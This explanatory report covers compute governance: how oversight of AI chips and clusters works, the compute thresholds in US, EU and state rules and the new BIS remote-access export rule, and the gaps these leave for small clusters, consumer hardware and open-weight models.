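# Gaps in the oversight of AI computing power: small clusters, consumer hardware and open-weight models

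## How oversight of computing power works

Compute governance oversees artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it runs on. *Compute* means computing power, either the machines themselves or the amount of calculation they perform. Developers of the most capable AI models need many thousands of specialised processors working together for months, and only a small number of companies make such processors, own them in bulk or rent them out. A government that wants to know who is building a very capable model, or to set conditions on the work, can require those companies to report large sales, verify who their customers are, or tell an authority before a very large job begins.

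Such oversight covers only what passes through regulated companies. It may therefore miss a rack of processors in a university basement, a gaming computer or a model that anyone can download. How much this matters depends on what those systems can do and why regulators chose to monitor hardware.

### Why hardware

An AI model has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of the three for a government to control. Once data or algorithms are published, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and attempts to restrict them tend to fail, as the United States found in the 1970s with the RSA encryption algorithm. A processor, by contrast, is a physical object that sits in one place and draws electricity, and while one person is using its full capacity,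 nobody else can use it.

The amount of compute also gives an early indication of what a model will be able to do. Researchers have found that a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters, a pattern known as scaling laws. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, whereas testing a model's abilities directly requires a finished model. Erben, Negele and colleagues point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that outsiders may also be able to check the compute figure without seeing trade secrets.

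But training compute is a rough guide to ability. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance at its one task with about a hundredth of the compute of a model like GPT-4. Erben and colleagues add that the link between training compute and ability has weakened, partly because newer models improve considerably when they use more compute to answer a question. For reasons like these, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) treats a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies, as a filter that picks out models for a closer look.

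Sastry and colleagues expect rules on the use of AI to play a part, but they give two reasons why regulating use instead of hardware, as the law does with most products, would fall short against the gravest risks. One copy of a model can run on relatively little hardware, so an authority would struggle to find every copy, especially once someone has stolen the model or posted it online. The harm can also spread far beyond the place where the model ran, since a design for a pathogen can be sent as easily as any other file. The case for monitoring how people build models therefore depends on how hard it is to monitor how people use them, and that difficulty remains in full for every model that has already left its developer's control.

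### Building, running and changing a model

An AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. *Training* sets those numbers. The developer feeds in data, usually text cut into short pieces called tokens, and software adjusts the parameters a little after each batch so that the model's predictions improve. *Inference* is running the trained model to get outputs, such as an answer to a question. *Fine-tuning* is further training that changes an existing model's behaviour for a small part of the original cost. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the file, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and fine-tune it.

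An *AI chip* is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that AI requires. Nvidia's H100 is commonly used as a reference for comparison. Sastry and colleagues use the term only for high-end products meant for data centres, which excludes the graphics cards in gaming computers even though they do much the same arithmetic. A *cluster* is a group of AI chips networked so that they can work on one task.

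Engineers measure computing work in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, a chip's FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed.

For most language models a short formula gives the total for training. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the calculation from input to prediction (the forward pass) takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about 4 more. The sum is the rule that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out:

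*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, works the sum for a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

The rule suits models that use all their parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters at a time, and Erben and colleagues advise counting only the active ones.

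One can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. This method matters more for oversight because the owner of a cluster can use it without knowing anything about the model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 H100s, using about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 peaks at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the cluster averaged 40% of that, the middle of the usual range, training would take about 70 days. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need more than three years, and Erben and colleagues think it unlikely that any training run will ever last longer than one year. A developer who wants to finish a model of that size while it is still useful therefore needs a large cluster.

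Fine-tuning and inference take far less compute per job than the original training. Erben and colleagues examined one fine-tuning step for Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the Llama model. The step took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 80,000 times less than the original training, and Meta's cluster could in theory finish it in about 75 seconds. Producing a thousand tokens of text with the model takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP (2 per parameter per token), which is less than a second of one H100's peak output. Inference still uses most of the world's AI compute, as Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024, but that use is spread across billions of small jobs. Most proposals for hardware-level monitoring are designed for training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation.

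### Four properties, and where the chips have to be

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. Each of these properties holds better for some arrangements of chips than for others.

Large clusters are detectable because they use a lot of power and need extensive infrastructure. An Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. A building that houses such a cluster needs permits, a heavy power connection and cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. This kind of detection depends on many chips being in one place. A single server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, as much as a powerful electric shower. Even at a large site, detection reveals little beyond the location, since most data centres also run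 plenty of work unrelated to AI. An owner could also hide the cluster underground or inside another industrial plant, at some expense.

Compute is *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. This helps a regulator when the holder and the user are different people, because a company that rents out chips can cut off a customer within minutes. If the user owns the chips, no provider can cut them off, so the state has to stop the sale beforehand or seize the machine. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that would stop working unless an authority kept renewing a digital licence, but they consider the security and privacy risks so serious that only extreme dangers might justify the idea.

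Chips are also *quantifiable*, meaning that they are easy to count and each has a rated speed, memory and connection bandwidth. Rental companies bill by the chip-hour, so they already have the usage figures. But calculating the total computing power used for a job requires information about all the chips that worked on it. If a customer splits the work among three companies, each has only part of the figure and no reason to suspect that there is more. How to measure computing power is also not fully settled. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists as unsolved which specifications of chips and clusters matter for training, how to classify workloads, and how to verify where a chip is.

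The *concentrated supply chain* is the property that depends least on the user. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. They estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. With so few manufacturers, a regulator can tell where a chip was made, but needs records of each later sale to know where it is now. Concentration also helps only with the products that the rules name. Gaming cards come from similarly few manufacturers, but shops then sell them to a very large number of buyers.

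### From chip maker to user

A law can impose duties at several points between the manufacture of a chip and the use of an AI model. The table lists these points in order, first for the chip and then for the model it helps to produce.

| Point in the chain | What it controls | Duties that can attach |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | New AI chips | Give each chip an identifier; report sales; refuse certain buyers |
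| Server seller or reseller | Complete machines | Report transfers; check who the final user is |
| Data centre | Installed chips, power and networking | Report location and total computing power |
| Compute provider | Rented time on chips | Verify customers; keep records; report very large jobs; cut off access |
| Developer | Training runs | Notify an authority; test the model; guard the weights |
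| Model | The file of weights | Meet safety conditions before release |
| User | Inference and fine-tuning | Obey rules on particular uses; answer for harm |

Compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power, attract the most interest because most AI developers rent their chips. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose four roles for providers: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules. Providers could do much of this without reading anyone's data. Heim and colleagues argue that non-confidential information, most of which providers already have, is enough to determine what type of job is running and how much compute it has used. For instance, a cluster that serves the public has constant internet traffic, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site.

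Some of the points merge in practice. Google and Meta train models in data centres they own, so no outside company provides the computing power and the duty has to fall on the developer. The same is true of a hobbyist with a graphics card, who is much harder for a regulator to find.

Duties near the top of the table also apply only to models that developers have not yet built. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the file no longer depends on the chips that produced it. Any safety condition on the model must have taken effect before publication, because afterwards regulators can regulate only the user.

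### How a system can fall outside

The simplest way for computing to escape oversight is to use too few chips to reach a regulatory threshold. Part of this gap is deliberate. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to leave small-scale computing alone, because monitoring it would intrude on ordinary people's privacy and burden harmless work. They also accept that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls each year, so systems below a fixed threshold will become more capable.

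A large number of chips can also be divided among sites or providers, so that each part looks small. Many proposals assume that the largest training runs need big, detectable clusters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes how newer training methods weaken that assumption.

Other hardware escapes oversight because nobody sells it as AI hardware. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to training a model on many linked gaming cards in one place. Performance would be lower, but they thought that might not deter a motivated group. Oversight can also miss people who run jobs on their own machines, because no compute provider is there to verify their identity or keep a record of the work.

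Finally, the model may already be in circulation. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), compute-based rules work well for assigning duties to those who train the most advanced models, but they offer fewer ways to control smaller open-weight models on consumer hardware, although rules on the finished product may still catch some uses. An open-weight model on a home computer combines nearly all of these gaps because the chips are few, come from an ordinary shop and belong to the user. *Beyond Training* (2026) contrasts this case with networks that divide a model's work among many strangers' computers. Such a network has an identity that somebody could monitor, while a lone machine has no shared point where anyone could monitor it.

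## What current and proposed rules cover

Most laws with a compute threshold apply it to the training of a model, so their duties fall on the model's developer. Among the rules in the table, only a US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now binds companies that sell AI chips or rent out access to them. Its threshold counts only computing power that goes to companies from China and other listed countries.

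| Rule | Who has duties | Threshold | Who is left out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Developers of very large models; owners of very large clusters | 10²⁶ FLOP for a training run; 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster | Anyone with a smaller model or cluster | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| US proposal on customer checks | US cloud companies and their resellers | None for identity checks; training of a large AI model for reports | US customers; users who own their chips | Proposal of January 2024; apparently no final rule |
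| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | 10²⁵ FLOP for the strictest duties | Compute providers; smaller models, from the strictest duties | In force |
| California SB 53 | Developers | 10²⁶ FLOP; some duties also need revenue above $500 million | Compute providers; developers of smaller models | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers | 10²⁶ FLOP | Compute providers; developers of smaller models | Takes effect January 2027 |
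| US rule on remote access | Sellers of AI chips and servers; data centres outside the US | About 758 H100s' worth of access for companies from listed countries | Data centres in the US; most other customers | In force since November 2026 |

### Executive Order 14110 and the plan for customer checks

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, set separate thresholds for training runs and hardware. Developers had to tell the federal government about any model that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train and share its safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP.

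The hardware duty required anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large cluster to report its location and computing power, even if they did not develop models. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. An H100 peaks at close to 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the threshold was about 100,000 H100s, or about 50,000 using the chip's faster 8-bit arithmetic.

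Very few clusters were large enough to require reporting. Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 405B was well below the threshold for clusters, and the model, at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was well below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for training runs. A developer could also have carried out a reportable training run on hardware that nobody had to report, because a cluster the size of Meta's, running at 40% of peak speed, would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about six months. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

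A second measure, proposed by the US Commerce Department in January 2024, would have required American cloud companies to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, verifying who their foreign customers were and keeping records. Companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers, internet addresses and the identity of the account's ultimate owner (Allison and Triolo, 2024, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*). The requirement would also have applied to resellers, which buy capacity from a large cloud and sell it on.

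The provider would also have had to tell Commerce when a foreign customer set out to train a large AI model, and report the expected compute, the start and end dates, and the customer's security practices. The government could have ordered the provider to close the account if the customer turned out to be a malicious hacker or came from a country with a record of sponsoring hacking.

The plan had no minimum size for the identity checks, so it would have applied to small foreign customers that no developer law covers. But the plan depended on what customers chose to disclose. As Allison and Triolo point out, a cloud company can see that somebody is using a lot of capacity, but would have to ask the customer how it tests its models or whether hackers have ever broken in. The plan did not cover American customers or foreign companies renting from foreign clouds.

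Commerce planned to issue a final rule by the end of 2024. It had not done so by 30 January 2025, when *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data* (Harrell 2025) still called the requirements a draft, and no final rule seems to have followed. A bill from June 2026 suggests the same, because it would allow cloud companies to report suspicious customers voluntarily, which would make little sense if they already had to. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 also removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks rest on an older order, which Trump signed in January 2021 after the SolarWinds hack, in which hackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks.

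### Laws on the developers of large models

The EU's AI Act places its duties on whoever develops a general-purpose AI model and puts it on the European market (the "provider", in the Act's terms). The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be as capable as models above it.

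Developers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, mostly concerning documentation and copyright, and separate terms apply to open and modified models. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as a rough threshold for counting a model as general-purpose. The small language model in their worked example falls just under it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only those that also have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold after amendments in 2026 brought it close to the Californian law. Illinois SB 315 also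 applies to developers of frontier models, the usual term in American law for the most capable models.

The tenfold difference between Europe and California matters in practice. Llama 3.1 405B is above the European line and below the Californian one.

None of these laws requires companies that rent out chips to ask what their customers are training, or to report it to anyone. Google has duties for the models it trains itself, but not for those that customers train on its rented chips. Regulators therefore learn about a training run mainly from the developer, or from an employee who comes forward. This is reasonable for a few famous companies with billions in revenue, which could hardly hide a new model and have little reason to. It works less well for a developer that no regulator has heard of, because nobody else has to provide figures that regulators could check against the developer's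 own.

### Why the United States turned to rented chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the licence requirement to any company that is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is. Sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore need a licence too. BIS confirmed this on 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5* (2026).

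BIS had long advised that providing computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could therefore apparently rent time on them abroad without breaking the law. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there to serve China.

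BIS responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because of a recent executive order. An "SI semiconductor" is therefore an AI chip.

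### The licence requirement and its threshold

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies from the listed countries. The list has 22 countries besides Macau, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). BIS will decide each application case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban.

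The set amount is 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by bit length puts fast, coarse arithmetic and slower, finer arithmetic on one scale. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and half as many 16-bit ones, so both give the same result:

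1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832 TPP

Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. The number of H100s at the line is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

That is 95 servers of eight chips each. Because the threshold is fixed in TPP, fewer chips are needed to reach it as chips improve. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips would exceed it, or 223 of the newer B300s. Four of Nvidia's GB300 racks, each with 72 chips, would be enough.

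By the standards of the industry this is small. Ninety-five servers draw roughly one megawatt, whereas BIS guidance of May 2025 had directed suppliers' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. Meta's Llama cluster was more than twenty times the size. Still, 758 chips can do a good deal if they run for long enough. A company that rented 757 H100s for a year, just under the line, and got 40% of their peak speed would have:

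757 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The American threshold for a year's rental is therefore almost the same size as the European threshold for a model's training compute, 10²⁵ FLOP, though nothing suggests that BIS intended this. Reaching California's 10²⁶ with those chips would take over ten years. Unlike the developer laws, the export rule measures the capacity a customer can use, whatever the customer does with it, so a company that only runs finished models counts the same as one that trains them.

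### Linked data centres

BIS adds up capacity within a single site and across "linked data centres", which are facilities whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they operate as one. An operator serving Chinese customers with 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in Japan would exceed the threshold if the two sites work as a single pool. Executive Order 14110 counted only machines in one building or campus.

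Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule does not settle whether an operator must add together the access it gives to separate restricted customers. If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 80 H100s from one data centre, the total is above the threshold, but each firm is far below it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider keeping capacity for restricted customers separate, and predicts that the threshold and the counting method will be main subjects of the public comments.

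The definition does not seem to include data centres that belong to different companies and share nothing, even if one customer rents from both.

### What suppliers and data centres must find out

The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, and in export law "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. To discourage suppliers from asking as little as possible, BIS expects every supplier to obtain information about the foreign data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. If the data centre refuses or can't say, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

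In effect, this is a KYC rule for foreign data centres, enforced through the supply of new chips. It resembles the 2024 proposal for American cloud providers, except that the information goes to the chip seller, which must be able to provide it to BIS.

The inquiry also covers the customers of a data centre's customers. For example, when a data centre rents chips to a Japanese company, the access counts towards the threshold if that company uses it to train a model for a Chinese firm, helps to train one, or merely provides models to such a firm. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that existing rental contracts may not give operators the right to demand this information from their customers' customers.

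The rule covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre bought its chips lawfully and later starts serving restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that requires a licence, even though the machines have not moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this binds whoever holds the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it. Data centres that were already providing a "significant" volume of computing power to restricted companies must have a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. BIS has not defined "significant" for this purpose, but WilmerHale thinks it probably means the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

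These later duties will be harder to enforce than the check at the time of sale. An operator that wants more Nvidia chips next year has a strong reason to answer its supplier's questions, but no supplier is questioning operators that already have all the chips they need or bought them second-hand.

### A test by share instead of size

BIS has also published a new interpretation of its 2023 rule, which required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" from a listed country. Under it, the phrase covers cases where such a company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of the centre's total computing power. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS maintains that the rule has always meant this and advises companies that understood it more narrowly to disclose their violations.

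This reading may matter more for small clusters than the new threshold. The test is the share of a data centre's capacity that a Chinese company uses, and BIS sets no minimum size, so a site with 200 H100s would apparently need a licence if a Chinese company used 101 of them. The reading may not hold, however. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable, and companies can fairly object that BIS told them for years that renting out computing power was not an export.

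### The exception for recommender systems

Restricted companies can still rent any amount of computing power above the new threshold if they use it for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank products and posts. The system must do nothing else and must not generate new content, and the arrangement must be reported to BIS. BIS justifies the exception by saying that such systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

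Chinese internet companies run recommender systems at enormous scale, so the exception could cover many chips. But the same chips can train a language model, and BIS will depend on the operator to notice if a customer switches to that use.

### Five more countries, and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

Exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require a licence regardless of the chips' intended use, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees an unusually high risk that they will be diverted to forbidden buyers. No minimum quantity seems to apply, so the government learns of even a small cluster in these countries when someone buys the chips. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*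 (2026), the report must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the destination. Holland & Knight add that a separate licence requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

BIS can add countries to the list of five, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls. These measures partly address a weakness of the list, that data centres can move to a country that isn't on it.

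The same rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 but the government never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for advanced AI chips almost everywhere. The United States and 18 allies could have traded freely, while licences for arms-embargoed countries would nearly always have been refused. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives the default allowance for each remaining country as 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s. Small orders would have needed no licence, up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s.

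The new threshold is less than half of that small-order limit, so the rule is stricter for Chinese companies that rent, but it is looser for most other buyers. A Polish or Swiss company would have been subject to the national allowance under the Diffusion Rule. It can now generally buy any number of chips without a licence, as long as it does not plan to provide a restricted company with more than the threshold. A programme for approved data centres and a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models also ended with the Diffusion Rule.

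### What the export rule leaves out, and whether it will stand

The new rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country have not been exported. According to the National Law Review, it does not apply to a Chinese company that rents from a data centre in Virginia, even though the chips would be the same and American officials could visit the building much more easily. The 2024 KYC proposal would have covered that customer.

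The rule also targets particular countries, so it does little for oversight of AI in general. A developer with no tie to a listed country can rent 10,000 H100s in Norway without triggering the threshold. So can an extremist group or a careless start-up, unless a company from a listed country is behind it.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports, but WilmerHale questions whether this covers foreign companies renting out computing power. BIS had supported a bill to grant it that authority, apparently because it thought it needed one. The doubt mainly concerns rental by data centres that already have their chips. BIS has controlled chip sales for years, and refusing a licence for new hardware because of what the buyer will do with it is a more familiar use of its powers.

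### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act, the bill that BIS supported, would amend the 2018 law so that BIS could regulate remote access to controlled items, issue licences for it and impose penalties. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026), and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. It had not become law by 18 November 2026, when WilmerHale wrote about the new rule. The bill would mostly settle who has the power to make rules. BIS would still have to decide which customers and what amounts of computing power to cover, and it could include data centres in the United States.

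The Cloud Security Act is much more modest. Representatives John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced it on 26 June 2026 out of concern that China could rent computing power from American clouds that it is not allowed to buy. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. This would help providers that notice possible misuse but worry about the legal consequences of reporting it, though it would not require providers to look for misuse. The bill does not appear to have advanced.

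Congress may also ban remote access through the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties want to attach chip controls to the bill, and that one text in circulation, a revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. House leaders of both parties have supported adding some form of chip restrictions. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

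## Clusters below the thresholds

The thresholds in these rules differ so widely that no single number of chips defines a small cluster. An owner of 500 H100s, enough to fill 63 servers, would not have had to report them under Executive Order 14110, whose reporting threshold for clusters was about 200 times as high. The US rule on remote access would not cover them either, because it begins to apply at 758 H100s. But shipping the same 500 chips to Malaysia generally requires a licence, and apparently shipping only five would too.

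A small cluster is best defined relative to a particular rule. A cluster is small under a rule if someone could use all of it nonstop and still not reach the rule's threshold. For rules about hardware, checking this only requires counting chips. For rules about training runs, the definition also needs a time limit, since even a handful of chips will eventually reach 10²⁶ FLOP. One year is a reasonable limit because Erben and colleagues doubt that any training run will ever last longer.

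Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, assume that chips average 40% of their peak speed in large training runs. (Several of them work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.) At that rate, one H100 gives in a year:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 1.26 × 10²² FLOP

Dividing a training threshold by this figure converts it into a number of H100s.

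| Rule | Threshold | H100s needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rough line for a general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | 8 |
| US rule on remote access | 12,000,000 TPP | 758 |
| EU AI Act, strictest duties | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 800 |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | about 8,000 |
| Executive Order 14110, duty on clusters (revoked) | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | about 100,000 |

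A cluster of 3,000 H100s therefore counts as large under the European threshold but small under California's. Under a proposal to register clusters from 16 H100s upwards, almost every cluster in a data centre would count as large. The figures for the developer laws show only what a cluster could be used to train. A company that owns 10,000 H100s but uses them only to run finished models has no duties under SB 53, because it has not trained anything.

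### What a small cluster can train

Sixteen H100s fit in two servers. In a year they give:

16 × (1.26 × 10²²) ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

OpenAI's GPT-3, one of the most capable language models of 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, that took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which the two servers would need about a year and a half to match. Pilz and colleagues' estimate for Colossus, the AI company xAI's data centre in Tennessee, works out at about $35,000 per chip, including the servers and networking. Sixteen chips at that price cost $560,000. Renting them for a year would cost about $280,000 at $2 per chip per hour, the rate in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its estimates of chip ownership.

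With 500 H100s, the yearly total rises to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule gives the same figure for Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Pilz and colleagues list this model among the 25 largest known training runs as of March 2025, so not long ago a cluster of this size could have produced one of the more heavily trained models in the world.

A cluster of 750 H100s, just under the American limit for remote access, could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, still short of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. Buying the cluster would cost about $26 million, and renting it for the year about $13 million. Training Llama 3.1 405B on it would take more than four years. A customer could get the same yearly total by renting 9,000 H100s for a single month. Both arrangements would count equally toward a threshold for training compute, but the larger cluster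 would count as 12 times the size under a threshold for capacity.

A 750-chip cluster is still far from the frontier. Colossus, the largest known AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and could do the small cluster's work for a year in about 33 hours. A year later, according to Epoch AI, the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle provides computing power to OpenAI, had the equivalent of about 510,000 H100s. Using that whole site for 100 days would produce about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 190 times what the small cluster produces in a year. Actual training runs may well be smaller, since Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned systems were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs needed. But even a tenth of the Abilene figure is almost twenty times the small cluster's yearly total.

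The yearly totals also overstate what small clusters can do, because they assume that nothing breaks, that nobody else needs the machines and that the developer gets the training right the first time. A team would spend part of the year on experiments and failed attempts, which the figures for finished models leave out.

Nobody is going to train a current frontier model from scratch on 750 H100s, although the compute needed for a given level of ability falls each year. But a cluster of that size can fine-tune or run an existing model. It could do the fine-tuning step for Tülu 405B in about half an hour. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training and only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits in the 1.28 terabytes of memory on 16 H100s. The two servers that could not quite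 train GPT-3 in a year can therefore run far better models than GPT-3, and a threshold based on training compute does not measure this capacity.

### Who rents it out, and who runs it

How easily a government could oversee 500 H100s depends heavily on who operates them.

When a customer rents a small cluster from a large provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, the provider has the billing records, and the government knows where to find the provider. The main thing missing is a legal duty to use those records, which a rule addressed to a handful of companies could create.

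The customer might instead go to a small or specialised provider. Epoch AI counts at least dozens of *neoclouds*, companies that mainly rent out AI chips. A neocloud has much the same billing records as Amazon, but a regulator has to know that the firm exists before it can ask for them. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, owned the equivalent of about 850,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and it cites an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 in the United States and Europe combined. It is not always obvious which kind of provider a customer is dealing with, because Microsoft rents some of its capacity from neoclouds and rents it on to its own customers, as Epoch AI explains in *AI Chip Owners*.

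A company, university or government may also own the 500 chips and run them itself, without a provider. Outsiders then have their best chance to learn about the chips when the owner buys them. Some owners have far more hardware. The car maker Tesla disclosed that it had the equivalent of 120,000 H100s for AI training in September 2025. KYC checks on cloud customers would not cover those chips, however low the threshold.

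### Who owns the world's AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were probably running. To convert another chip to H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, so a Google chip that is 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3 H100s.

Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The industry calls them *hyperscalers* because of the size of their data centres. Ownership is therefore becoming more concentrated, at least by share.

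To produce these figures, Epoch AI estimates how many chips each maker has sold from the maker's revenue and typical prices, then divides the chips among buyers. For Nvidia, it relies on the company's statements that four or five large customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, analysts' estimates for each customer, and the customers' spending on equipment. It puts the chips it cannot assign in a category called "Other". The method should capture nearly all legal sales by the main manufacturers, but some of the estimates are much firmer than others. For example, CoreWeave publishes its number of chips and its power capacity, while evidence on Oracle before 2025 is limited.

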